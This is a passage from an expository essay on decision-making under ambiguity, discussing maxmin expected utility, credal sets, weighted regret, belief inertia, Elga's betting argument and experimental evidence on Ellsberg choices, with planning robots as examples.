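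The same thing happens when designers build a set from data. The robot has tried a manoeuvre ten times and slipped three times. A standard 95% confidence interval for its slip rate runs from 0.07 to 0.65, and a 90% interval from 0.09 to 0.61. If the manoeuvre is worth 10 without a slip and nothing with one, its worst-case expected value is about 3.5 with the wider interval and 3.9 with the narrower one. If a safe alternative is worth 3.7, the robot takes it at the 95% level and attempts the manoeuvre at the 90% level, although nothing about the ice or the robot favours one level over the other.

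### Softening the edge

Some sharp limits on the set reflect real knowledge. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of the Monty Hall problem. A host hides a prize at random behind one of three doors, a contestant picks a door, and the host opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. She can then keep her door or switch. The chance that the host opens the door with the prize is exactly 0, and allowing other values would only discard knowledge. She doesn't know how he chooses when both of the other doors are empty, so her set allows every way of choosing. Always switching wins whenever her first pick was wrong, which has a chance of 2/3 under every distribution in the set. The maxmin rule therefore leads her to switch, as in the usual solution, but without the assumption that the host chooses at random.

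The slip rate has no such natural boundary. Halpern and Leung criticize sets without one in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, using the example of a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, the fall breaks one cupcake. If they are fifteen feet high, it breaks ten, and the customer won't accept the delivery. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay to open the box and check.

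| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

A maxmin robot goes back, while a regret-minimising robot checks. Suppose a passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. But prior-by-prior updating keeps both models, and each still assigns probability 1 to its original number of broken cupcakes, so neither robot changes its choice. Neither would do so even if the first 990 cupcakes were intact, which has a chance of 1 in 100 if one is broken and less than 1 in $10^{23}$ if ten are.

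Halpern and Leung propose giving each distribution a weight. If all the weights start at 1, then after evidence $E$ the weight of $p$ is its likelihood relative to the best in the set,

$$\alpha_p = \frac{p(E)}{\max_{q} q(E)},$$

and the agent minimises its largest *weighted* regret. After the report about the first 100 cupcakes, the model with ten broken has a weight of 0.39. The largest weighted regret is then about 3,900 for continuing, 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back, so the robot continues. If one fixed distribution generates all the data, the weights of the others almost surely shrink towards 0, and the agent ends up maximising expected utility. The method is unsuitable if the distribution can change between observations, as it can for a drone in shifting wind.

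Weights can also soften the maxmin rule. Halpern and Leung credit Alain Chateauneuf and José Faro with a weighted version, though it has no rule for updating the weights. The penalties in variational preferences have a similar effect. In the example with plans A and B, the planner still chooses A if the third model carries a penalty of more than 1.

Halpern and Leung's agent uses its weights to find a maximum, not an average. It therefore avoids Grünwald and Halpern's objection that a soft boundary can be read as a probability distribution over the distributions, which would turn the agent back into an ordinary Bayesian. But someone still has to choose the starting weights. If the engineer's far-fetched model starts with a weight of 1, it counts in full until data arrive.

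### What the agent knows and what it acts on

Another remedy is to use two sets. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, distinguish the set of distributions that an agent's information allows from the set over which it takes the worst case. Under their axioms the second set lies inside the first. Under some further axioms, the agent gets the second set $C$ by shrinking the first set $P$ towards its centre $s(P)$:

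$$C = (1 - \varepsilon)\{s(P)\} + \varepsilon P.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the agent dislikes imprecise information. At 0 the agent maximises expected utility at the centre, and at 1 it applies the maxmin rule to the whole set of probability distributions it can't rule out. The formula is Ellsberg's compromise between a best estimate and the worst case, derived from axioms that include the agent's information.

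Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004) take the centre from the information in an earlier version, *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information*. This centre might be a statistical estimate or the dominant scientific theory. They think the maxmin rule has a reputation for extreme pessimism because people confuse the set the evidence allows with the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. But the reputation is fair for a planner whose designers include every model they can't rule out.

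Suppose the centre gives equal weight to the first two models in the example. Plan A is then worth $9(1 - \varepsilon) + 5\varepsilon$, and the planner keeps A as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 3/4. This is the Bayesian's threshold, because the formula treats whichever model is worst for a plan as if it had probability $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ describes the agent's attitude and doesn't fall when the worst model is implausible. If A loses 100 under the third model, the planner keeps A only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.03. Shrinking the set reduces the influence of ordinary bad models, but an absurd model with a terrible payoff can still determine the choice.

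### Which uncertainty goes into the set

A planner is usually uncertain about many things, and its designers must decide which to put into the set and which to average over. The AI researcher Nate Soares shows how much can depend on this decision in *Knightian uncertainty*, a post that argues against the maxmin rule. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and you must open drawer A or drawer B.

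| | Drawer A | Expected gain from A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 | $3 | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 | $5 | Gain $10 |

Suppose you have no probability for which box you face but trust the odds inside the drawers. If utility is measured in dollars, drawer A has an expected utility of at least 3 and drawer B of at least 2. The maxmin rule therefore chooses A, and you lose $1,000 with probability 99%. An expected utility maximiser would choose A only if they gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6.

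Soares concludes that the rule doesn't provide the caution people want from it. An agent following it is cautious about one kind of uncertainty but gambles freely on the rest. He thinks caution about large losses belongs in the utility function. That seems right for this game, since an agent that minded losing $1,000 much more than it valued the rare win would open drawer B under either rule.

The game also shows how fragile the split is. Suppose the designers treat the 1% as an estimate and allow it to be as low as 0.998%. In Box 1, drawer A is then worth slightly less than $1 in the worst case, so the agent opens drawer B. Whether the agent accepts a 99% chance of losing $1,000 therefore depends on whether the designers model a difference of 0.002 percentage points.

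Soares also describes a tennis match that has already finished. A friend whom you trust completely gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player called Anabel won. You haven't worked out whether it's true. If you reasoned perfectly, your credence that she won would be either 0 or 1, so you put both numbers into your set. A bookmaker then offers you odds of a billion to one on the player of your choice. A bet on either player loses its stake in the worst case, so under the maxmin rule you refuse the offer, whatever the odds.

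Raiffa's coin is a partial answer. If you can commit to letting it pick which player you bet on, you have an even chance of winning a billion times your stake, and under the maxmin rule you accept the bet. But the coin doesn't help if the bookmaker will take bets only on Anabel.

The same problem can arise without a logical puzzle. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the philosopher Aron Vallinder takes the standard view to be that a past event has an objective chance of 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Vallinder points out that if someone includes every chance their evidence leaves open, and they don't know how likely a past event was beforehand, their set may have to cover everything from 0 to 1. Much of what a planner needs to know is already settled in this way. For example, a program it relies on either has a certain bug or doesn't. If the planner's designers give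 it one model with the bug and one without, it will judge every plan that the bug could harm as if the bug were there. If they use a single model with the bug rate of earlier releases, it will treat the bug as an ordinary risk.

Soares considers any such split arbitrary because, in his view, all of this uncertainty is in the agent's head. That goes too far, since a bug rate measured over a thousand releases is better evidence than a guess. But evidence comes in degrees, and the rule requires a yes or no for each unknown quantity.

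### Ignorance depends on the description

A designer with no evidence might want the set to express ignorance, but what counts as ignorance depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If we divide the lengths into 0–1 and 1–2 metres and treat the two ranges as equally likely, the probability that the next box has sides of at most 1 metre is 1/2. A box has sides of at most 1 metre exactly when its faces are at most 1 square metre. But if we divide the face areas, which go up to 4 square metres, into four equal ranges and treat those as equally likely, the probability is 1/4.

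These answers are single probabilities, but the same problem can arise with a set. Suppose the designer starts with every distribution over the ranges and shrinks this set towards its centre with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the designer measured lengths, there are two ranges, and the chance of a small box lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the designer measured areas, there are four ranges, and the chance lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A ticket that pays 10 for a small box is worth 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the agent prefers the ticket to a sure 3 only if the designer measured lengths.

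Gajdos and colleagues acknowledged this in 2004 with an example about currencies. If a dollar will be worth between £0.50 and £1, the midpoint is £0.75. The same range can be stated as a pound being worth between $1 and $2, but the midpoint is then $1.50, which makes a dollar worth about £0.67. Their later paper shows what removing the dependence requires. If a bet wins in one state and there is no information about which state holds, an agent that is neutral towards imprecision values the bet at 1/2 of the prize when there are two states and 1/3 when there are three. Requiring the value to be the same in both cases rules out neutral agents. In their model it leaves only $\varepsilon = 1$, so the agent must take the worst case over everything it can't exclude.

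Bradley reports a more general theorem that only the set of all distributions stays the same under every redescription of the possibilities. With that set, however, a plan's lowest expected utility is just the utility of its worst possible outcome, so the agent is back to plain pessimism, which ranks Ellsberg's four bets equally.

### Sets that never learn

Prior-by-prior updating also fails to produce learning when the set contains all distributions. Under some of them, each head makes tails more likely on the next toss, so no run of heads can narrow the range of probabilities for the next toss. This failure is called inertia, and it persists even if the set is limited to distributions whose predictions change sensibly with the evidence.

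Bradley describes a family of sensible priors for a coin of unknown bias. Each has a starting probability of heads $\gamma$ and a stubbornness $\lambda > 0$. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{\gamma\lambda + h}{\lambda + n}.$$

The stubbornness works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses. As $n$ grows, the real tosses swamp them and the prior converges on the coin's true bias. But a set that includes every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and every $\lambda$ always contains members that haven't got there yet. Suppose the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the case Vallinder uses. The prior with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 8{,}000$ now gives heads a probability of

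$$\frac{7{,}600 + 500}{9{,}000} = 0.9.$$

Other members of the set give every other value between 0 and 1, so the range is the same as before the first toss. A maxmin agent would still pay nothing for a bet on heads or for a bet on tails.

Removing the priors with extreme starting points doesn't help. If $\gamma$ has to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a prior with $\gamma = 0.89$ and $\lambda = 8{,}750$ still gives heads a probability of 0.85 after the same 1,000 tosses. Vallinder proves that, whatever the data, the updated range still includes everything inside the original limits. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) similarly shows, for a wide class of sets, that prior-by-prior updating can't learn from the data without prior information, however strong the data are.

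The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia for the unknown coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no definite view about what the tosses would show. Vallinder replies that the same reasoning applies to almost every belief. A person who includes every prior their evidence permits has to start with a range from 0 to 1 for nearly everything. Excluding some priors means going beyond the evidence, which the set was supposed to avoid. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* traces this dilemma to the philosopher Roger White as well.

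Bradley goes beyond the evidence in just one respect, by putting a limit $\lambda_{\max}$ on stubbornness. The idea comes from Walley. The probability of heads then lies between

$$\frac{h}{n + \lambda_{\max}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{h + \lambda_{\max}}{n + \lambda_{\max}}.$$

Before any tosses, the range is 0 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is 0.499 to 0.501 if the limit is 2, and 0.25 to 0.75 if the limit is 1,000. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) prefers to prevent inertia with conditions on the set as a whole, but Bradley points out that this limit can be checked for one prior at a time.

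The limit also answers Soares's objection that a maxmin agent has to play defensively forever, however favorable the world turns out to be. The objection holds for an agent with an inert set. But after the 1,000 tosses, an agent with a limit of 2 values a ticket that pays 10 on heads at 4.99. The choice of limit still matters a good deal, since an agent with a limit of 1,000 values the same ticket at 2.50. Bradley regards this choice as a matter of how much risk of error a person will accept in order to learn quickly.

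### Whether single priors do better

A Bayesian also has to answer the question raised by the box factory, and has fewer ways to do so. Bradley notes that no single prior can give the same answers however we divide the categories. The sets with limited stubbornness can, so on this point they are an improvement. Suppose 6 of the first 10 boxes are small. With a limit of 2, the chance that the next one is small lies between 6/12 and 8/12, whether we put the large boxes into one category or three. A single prior with the same stubbornness and equal starting probabilities for each category gives 7/12 if the large boxes are in one category and 6.5/12 if they are in three.

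Equal weights also make a Bayesian sensitive to how many versions of a model are listed. In the example with plans A and B, an engineer might list seven slight variants of the third model beside the original two. The variants then have a combined weight of 7/9, which is above the threshold of 3/4, so the Bayesian switches to B. The maxmin planner gives the same answer for one variant as for seven. Excluding a model matters for a Bayesian too, because a model that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

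Sets of priors do worse than single priors at learning. Any one of Bradley's priors eventually converges on the coin's true bias, though a stubborn one may take a very long time, whereas the unlimited set never does. Vallinder adds that a permissive Bayesian theory allows someone to adopt a stubborn prior, while the rule of including everything the evidence permits requires them to keep all the stubborn priors. Using a set also adds the burden of deciding what to average over and what to put in the set, because a Bayesian averages over everything.

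Dependence on how we describe the possibilities is no worse with sets than with weights, and can be better, but dependence on which models are included is worse, not merely more visible. This is because designers using a set to choose between A and B have to decide whether the third model is possible at all, while designers using weights only have to decide whether it is more than 75% likely, which most people could do without having a precise number in mind. The advantage of weights shrinks as the stakes rise. If A loses 100 under the third model, the threshold is about 3%, and the designers may have no better grounds for deciding whether the model's probability is above that threshold than for deciding whether it belongs in a set.

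## Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Even if everyone agreed on the credal set, some critics would still think it irrational to choose by the worst case over it. Their objections apply to an agent that never receives evidence, so changing how the agent updates wouldn't answer them.

### Refusing a sure profit

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent has a single probability for every claim, however poor the evidence. His example of poor evidence is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think nobody should have a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga replies that they can't explain how someone without a precise probability should bet.

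A bookmaker offers an agent two bets on a claim $H$. Bet A loses 10 if $H$ is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if $H$ is true and loses 10 if it is false. The bookmaker waits for an answer to A before offering B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, and its opinion about $H$ doesn't change in between. The probabilities of $H$ in its credal set range from 0.1 to 0.9 (Elga's range stops at 0.8), and money counts as utility.

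| Bets accepted | $H$ true | $H$ false | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −7.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elga's main premise is that a rational agent accepts at least one of the bets. It needn't accept both, since someone confident in $H$ may prefer B alone. But an agent that refuses both gets nothing when it could have had 5 for certain by accepting both. An agent with a single probability for $H$ never refuses both, because A is a good bet if that probability is below 0.6 and B is if it is above 0.4. A maxmin agent that judges each bet separately refuses both. Elga says he has no further argument for the premise, and asks readers to vividly imagine an agent that turns down both bets.

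Elga then considers how a defender of imprecise probabilities might satisfy the premise. One option is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too vague to settle a probability is also too vague to settle a price. Another option is to say that acting narrows the agent's range, so that refusing A makes the agent confident enough in $H$ to accept B. But then someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

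The agent might instead refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga responds with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, her choice about B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A. He argues that if she may refuse B when nobody has offered her A, she may also refuse it after refusing A. He raises the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals isn't.

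The maxmin rule needs none of these repairs. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against the rule if the agent foresees its own later choices, and credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. If the agent has accepted A, then accepting B guarantees 5, while refusing it leaves a bet worth −7.5. If the agent has refused A, then accepting B is worth −7.5 and refusing it is worth 0. The agent therefore expects to end up with 5 if it accepts A and 0 if it doesn't, so it accepts both bets. Unlike the agent in the staged urn, it doesn't have to bind itself to anything. Sally's case also poses no problem, because an agent that has refused A treats B just as it would if it had never heard of A. It treats B differently only when it holds A, and then B has different consequences for its total.

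Chandler defends imprecise models more generally in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, arguing that some satisfy a principle only slightly weaker than Elga's.

The remaining objection is that a maxmin agent must foresee the second bet to avoid refusing both. If B comes as a surprise, the agent refuses A and then B, whereas an agent with a single probability accepts at least one of them even without warning. A company also refuses both bets if one department decides on A and another on B, each by its own worst case. A planner that scores whole policies avoids this mistake, but one that scores each proposed action separately doesn't.

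Elga's complaint about exact prices also applies to the maxmin rule. With a probability range from 0.1 to 0.8, a maxmin agent would pay at most $10 for the toothpaste ticket, which has a $100 prize, and would charge at least $80 to issue one. These exact cutoffs are awkward for anyone who adopts the rule because they think evidence can't support exact numbers. They matter less for a planner, because a program needs an exact rule anyway.

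### The least favourable prior

Refusing both of Elga's bets is a mistake because another plan does better whatever happens. Statisticians call a plan admissible if no other plan is at least as good in every case and better in some. Wald proved that, under standard conditions, every admissible plan is optimal for some prior or is a limit of plans that are. Although a maxmin agent has no single prior, if it can randomise, as in Raiffa's example, its choice in any one problem is optimal for some distribution in its set.

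Suppose a driver can take the coast road or the hill road and has two models of the weather. The credal set contains both models and every mixture of them.

| Route | Utility, first model | Utility, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 2 |
| Hills | 4 | 8 |

If the driver takes the coast road with probability $q$, the expected utility is $4 + 6q$ under the first model and $8 - 6q$ under the second. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $q = 1/3$, which guarantees an expected utility of 6. A Bayesian who gives the first model a weight of $w$ values the coast road at $2 + 8w$ and the hill road at $8 - 4w$. At $w = 1/2$ both are worth 6, so this Bayesian is indifferent between the two roads and any randomization over them, including the maxmin driver's. Any other weight would make one of the roads worth more than 6, which is why statisticians call $w = 1/2$ the least favourable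 prior.

The general argument uses the minimax theorem. With finitely many plans and a closed, convex credal set $\mathcal{M}$, it says that

$$\max_{\sigma} \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p[u(\sigma)] \;=\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \max_{\sigma} E_p[u(\sigma)] \;=\; V,$$

where $\sigma$ is any way of randomising among the plans. Let $\sigma^*$ be the maxmin choice and $p^*$ the distribution that achieves the minimum on the right. The maxmin choice is worth at least $V$ under every distribution, including $p^*$. But nothing is worth more than $V$ under $p^*$. So $\sigma^*$ is worth exactly $V$ under $p^*$, and an expected utility maximiser with that prior can't improve on it.

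The driver's ability to randomise is essential. Suppose a ferry is also available and worth 5 under both models. A maxmin driver who can't toss a coin takes the ferry, because the roads are worth only 2 and 4 in their worst cases. No Bayesian would do that, since for every $w$ at least one road has an expected value of 6 or more. As with Raiffa's coin, the toss helps only if the weather can't depend on how the coin lands.

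The maxmin rule also has the minor flaw that it can permit a weakly dominated plan. If two plans are both worth 3 under the first model, but one is worth 5 and the other 8 under the second, the rule ranks them equally. So does expected utility under the least favourable prior, which gives the first model all the weight. Designers can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the plan that does better under the other models.

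A more serious difficulty, which also arose with the heads and tails tickets, is that the least favourable prior changes with the problem. Suppose the hill road now has a toll that reduces its utility by 3, to 1 under the first model and 5 under the second. The maxmin driver still takes the coast road with probability 1/3, which now guarantees an expected utility of 4, but the least favourable weight on the first model falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The toll is no evidence about the weather, so it gives a Bayesian no reason to change that weight. A Bayesian with a weight of 1/2 would always take the coast road after the toll, and one with a weight of 1/4 would always have taken the hill road before it, so no single prior makes both of the maxmin driver's choices optimal.

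This can leave the driver worse off. Suppose the driver makes one trip without the toll and one with it, and the same model is correct for both. A driver who applies the maxmin rule to each trip separately gets 6 + 4 = 10 under either model. Taking the hill road on the toll-free trip, and the coast road with probability 2/3 on the toll trip, gives 4 + 7 = 11 under the first model and 8 + 3 = 11 under the second. So each of the driver's two choices is optimal for some prior, but together they are worse than another plan under both models.

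The remedy, as with Elga's bets, is to apply the maxmin rule to both trips at once, which leads the driver to choose the plan worth 11. A Bayesian can decide about each trip separately without making the mistake, because expected utilities add up under a fixed prior. Wald's theorem is therefore no objection to a maxmin agent that plans all its decisions together, but it shows what the agent loses by making them separately.

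### Two Bayesian imitators

Soares, who introduced the Game of Drawers as an objection to the maxmin rule, also tried to work out what kind of Bayesian would follow it, and described two. Paranoid Perry believes that nature settles every ambiguous question after seeing his choice, and always against him. Cautious Caul believes that every world allowed by the credal set exists, with a version of Caul in each, and cares only about the version with the worst odds.

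Suppose one tennis player beats another 99 times in 100, but you don't know which of them is better. A bookmaker offers you odds of two to one on the player of your choice. If you think each player is equally likely to be the better one, you expect to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units for each unit you stake. Perry thinks that whichever player he backs will turn out to be the weaker one, so he expects

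$$0.01 \times 2 - 0.99 \times 1 = -0.97,$$

and refuses. Caul refuses because one version of him would face exactly those odds. At a hundred to one, both would accept, since the bet is then worth 0.01 even with the weaker player.

Soares considers both characters unreasonable. Perry keeps believing that nature is hostile no matter how often it turns out to be harmless, and he believes this even about matches that have already finished. Caul would give up any amount in the other worlds for a tiny improvement in the worst one. Since the maxmin rule leads to the same choices, Soares thinks it must be unreasonable too.

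But an agent can act like Perry without sharing his beliefs. Someone may follow the rule because they have no good grounds for a prior, not because they believe nature is working against them. It would be unfair to criticise them for a bizarre belief they may not hold. Their choices can still be bad, and refusing two-to-one odds on either player looks bad. But Perry models the agent only when the agent can't use Raiffa's hedge, which would lead it to accept.

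Soares proposes putting caution into the utilities instead. A gamble that pays $101 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses $898 is better on average than a sure $100 by a tenth of a cent, but a sensible person might well refuse it, because losing $898 would hurt more than an extra dollar would help. If the figures were utilities instead of dollars, the person should take the gamble, since the utilities would already account for how much the loss hurts.

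This is right about the spread of outcomes, but no utility function can produce Ellsberg's choices, so Soares is in effect advising people to give them up. His method also requires probabilities to weight the utilities, and a planner may have adopted a credal set because it had none. He concedes that a Bayesian should play defensively against a real opponent, and that people who know they are overconfident may find the maxmin rule a useful heuristic.

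### What people do when they understand the choice

Al-Najjar and Weinstein judge rationality by whether people would be embarrassed by their choices once they understood them. They compare Ellsberg's choices to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge an event less likely than one of its special cases. Most people recognise that mistake when someone points it out, and fewer make it when they can earn a little money for a correct answer or discuss the question with others.

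Savage and others stood by the ambiguity-averse choices in Ellsberg's experiments even after hearing the case against them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people are misapplying a sensible distrust of bets with unknown odds. In ordinary life, whoever offers such a bet may have manipulated the odds, but in the experiments nobody can.

Another possible mistake is poor handling of layered probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested for this at the University of British Columbia with four urns, each containing ten balls that could be red or black. Participants picked a colour for each urn and won a prize if a ball of that colour was drawn. Before the draw, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They sold the bet only if a random offer was higher than this price, a rule meant to encourage them to name what the bet was worth to them. The original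 experiment had 104 participants and a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and a repeat had 38 participants and a prize of 20 dollars.

| Urn | Red balls | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| 3 | Any number from 0 to 10, equally likely | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| 4 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.95 | 7.74 |

The chance of winning is exactly 1/2 with urns 1, 3 and 4, although with urns 3 and 4 one has to average over the possible contents to see this. Decision theorists say that someone who values all three equally reduces compound lotteries. Someone who values urn 2 the same as urn 1 is neutral towards ambiguity. The two traits almost always went together:

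| | Reduced compound lotteries | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards ambiguity | 22 | 6 |
| Not neutral | 1 | 113 |

If failing to average correctly is an error, this suggests that ambiguity aversion is part of the same error. Only one of the 142 people set the same price for the three known urns and a lower one for the unknown urn, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's original theory implies. But Halevy points out that the version of the theory without roulette wheels makes no prediction about compound lotteries.

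The table probably overstates the connection, because both traits require exactly equal prices. Someone who set prices carelessly would fail both tests without having any particular attitude to ambiguity. Seventeen people set every price at exactly half the prize, perhaps because it was a round number, but the association remained strong when Halevy excluded them. The people who failed to reduce compound lotteries did so in different ways. Allowing for some noise, Halevy classified 58 of them as responding to how spread out the possible contents were, so that they priced urn 3 between urns 1 and 4. Another 58 priced urns 1 and 4 about equally but urn 3 differently.

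Results from later experiments differ on how close the connection is. *Is it All Connected?* also finds a particularly strong link between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to compound lotteries. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker one among 115 students who could win €50. Most of those who were neutral towards ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them weren't neutral towards ambiguity, and all of these were engineering students from an elite French school. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested students and policy makers, and found that most reduced compound lotteries when the known probabilities were simple enough. The link with ambiguity was much stronger when the extra layer of uncertainty was subjective.

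The engineers were good at probability, yet some still cared about ambiguity, so poor arithmetic can't fully explain why people care about it. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that a weaker link between how people treat ambiguity and how they treat compound risk leaves room to judge the two separately. But none of these experiments explained the choices to people and then let them reconsider, which the test of embarrassment requires.

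Jabarian (2022) reports that people may avoid ambiguity even when the risky alternative is objectively worse for them. If one option has a lower expected utility than another under every distribution in the set, its worst case is lower too, so the maxmin rule ranks it lower. Some choices in these experiments are therefore mistakes even by the rule that is supposed to justify them.

A planner that multiplies probabilities correctly and applies the maxmin rule only to unknown probabilities would behave like the one exception in Halevy's sample. Evidence about why other people dislike ambiguity does little to show whether such a planner is making an error.

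### When there are no grounds for a prior

The objections so far treat consistency as the main requirement of rationality. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that beliefs also need to be justified. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless, and stays certain whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but few people would call them rational.

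Justification can conflict with consistency when there is little evidence. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. You don't know whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical groups. You could answer 72.3% without contradicting yourself, but you would have no reason to choose that number.

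Their more practical example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but causes some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. Whatever the official decides, some babies will die and their parents will want an explanation. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to make up a prior and act on it as if it were knowledge. The official could instead follow standard practice unless there is a good reason to depart from it, or choose the option with the best worst case. They admit that neither approach is perfectly rational. The first favours the status quo, and the second violates the sure-thing principle, which they find very appealing. In their view, there may be no perfectly rational choice, just as a person may feel obliged both to give money to a beggar and to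 treat all equally poor people alike, but be unable to do both.

They add that the sure-thing principle is less compelling when theorists have to construct the states. In Ellsberg's problem with two urns, the principle applies only if every state specifies a ball from each urn. But the person draws from one urn and never finds out what the other would have produced. Only four bets are on offer, yet the theory requires the person to rank sixteen. Similarly, someone who starts a business in one industry never learns how they would have done in another.

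This doesn't excuse the choices in the three-colour problem, where anyone can see that the shared outcome is a yellow ball, and people violate the principle anyway. The demand for justification also applies to credal sets. An official who can't justify a probability of 0.3 may find it just as hard to justify a range from 0.1 to 0.5, although a wide range is a weaker claim.

Joyce, whom Elga quotes, makes a similar argument about belief alone, calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, someone with the same evidence about the stranger's bag would be wrong to settle on 54% even with unlimited computing power. Elga answers that requiring a single probability doesn't mean requiring a particular one, so several people could reasonably have different precise opinions about the toothpaste. That makes his position easier to accept, but it doesn't give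 any of them a reason for their number.

One can accept Joyce's view of belief and still reject the maxmin rule. Bradley and the philosopher Katie Steele defend imprecise beliefs, but the maxmin rule can require an agent to turn down free evidence, and they prefer decision rules that only permit this.

### Deciding when the evidence doesn't

An agent with imprecise beliefs may have no preference between some options. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, illustrate this with a group of epidemiologists, each with a different probability distribution, who advise a prime minister on whether to impose a lockdown. If they all think a lockdown is better, the evidence supports it. If they disagree, the prime minister still has to choose.

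A theorem published in 2010 by Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Schmeidler connects these two situations. An agent has two rankings. Under the objective ranking, which comes from Truman Bewley, one option is at least as good as another only if every distribution in the set agrees:

$$f \succsim^{*} g \iff E_p[u(f)] \ge E_p[u(g)] \;\text{ for all } p \in C.$$

The objective ranking leaves many pairs of options unranked. The subjective ranking covers every pair, and two axioms connect it to the objective one. Consistency requires the two rankings to agree on every pair that the objective one ranks. Default to certainty requires the agent to prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain option unless every distribution rates the option at least as highly. Given the usual background conditions, the subjective ranking must then be the maxmin rule with the same set $C$.

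The boat example shows why. Sailing has an expected utility of 146 according to one surveyor and 74 according to the other. Both rate it above a sure 73, so by consistency the agent must rank it at least as high as 73. If the sure outcome is worth 75 instead, one surveyor rates sailing below it, so the principle of default to certainty requires the agent to prefer the sure 75. The same reasoning applies to every sure outcome below 74 and every one above it. Sailing must therefore be worth exactly 74 to the agent, its lowest expected utility.

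Consistency is hard to object to, but it doesn't favour the maxmin rule. An agent that averages the surveyors' models also agrees with them whenever they agree with each other, and it values sailing at 110. Adding Default to certainty yields the maxmin rule, and it gives every surveyor a veto regardless of how much the others expect to gain. This is plausible if the sure outcome is acceptable, like staying at home, but less plausible for the health official, who has no safe option. The theorem therefore shows that the maxmin rule is one reasonable way to go beyond the evidence if one wants that kind of caution, but not that an agent with a credal set has to be cautious.

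The veto becomes harder to defend if the subjective ranking must also be dynamically consistent. Bastianello and colleagues ensure this consistency by adding imaginary experts to the committee until the set is rectangular. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, all the original members give one bet a 2/3 chance of winning, but the added experts lower its worst case to 4/9. The committee then rejects it in favor of a bet whose worst case is 1/2, because of opinions that none of the original members held.

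## The argument from exploitable model error

### When someone can rig the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who criticize ambiguity aversion, think it is rational to distrust unknown odds when betting on a horse race or buying a used car, because the other side may know the odds better or be able to change them. In their view, people who make Ellsberg's choices misapply this distrust. Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit this explanation partly to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who observed that people usually offer bets only when they have special information or beliefs.

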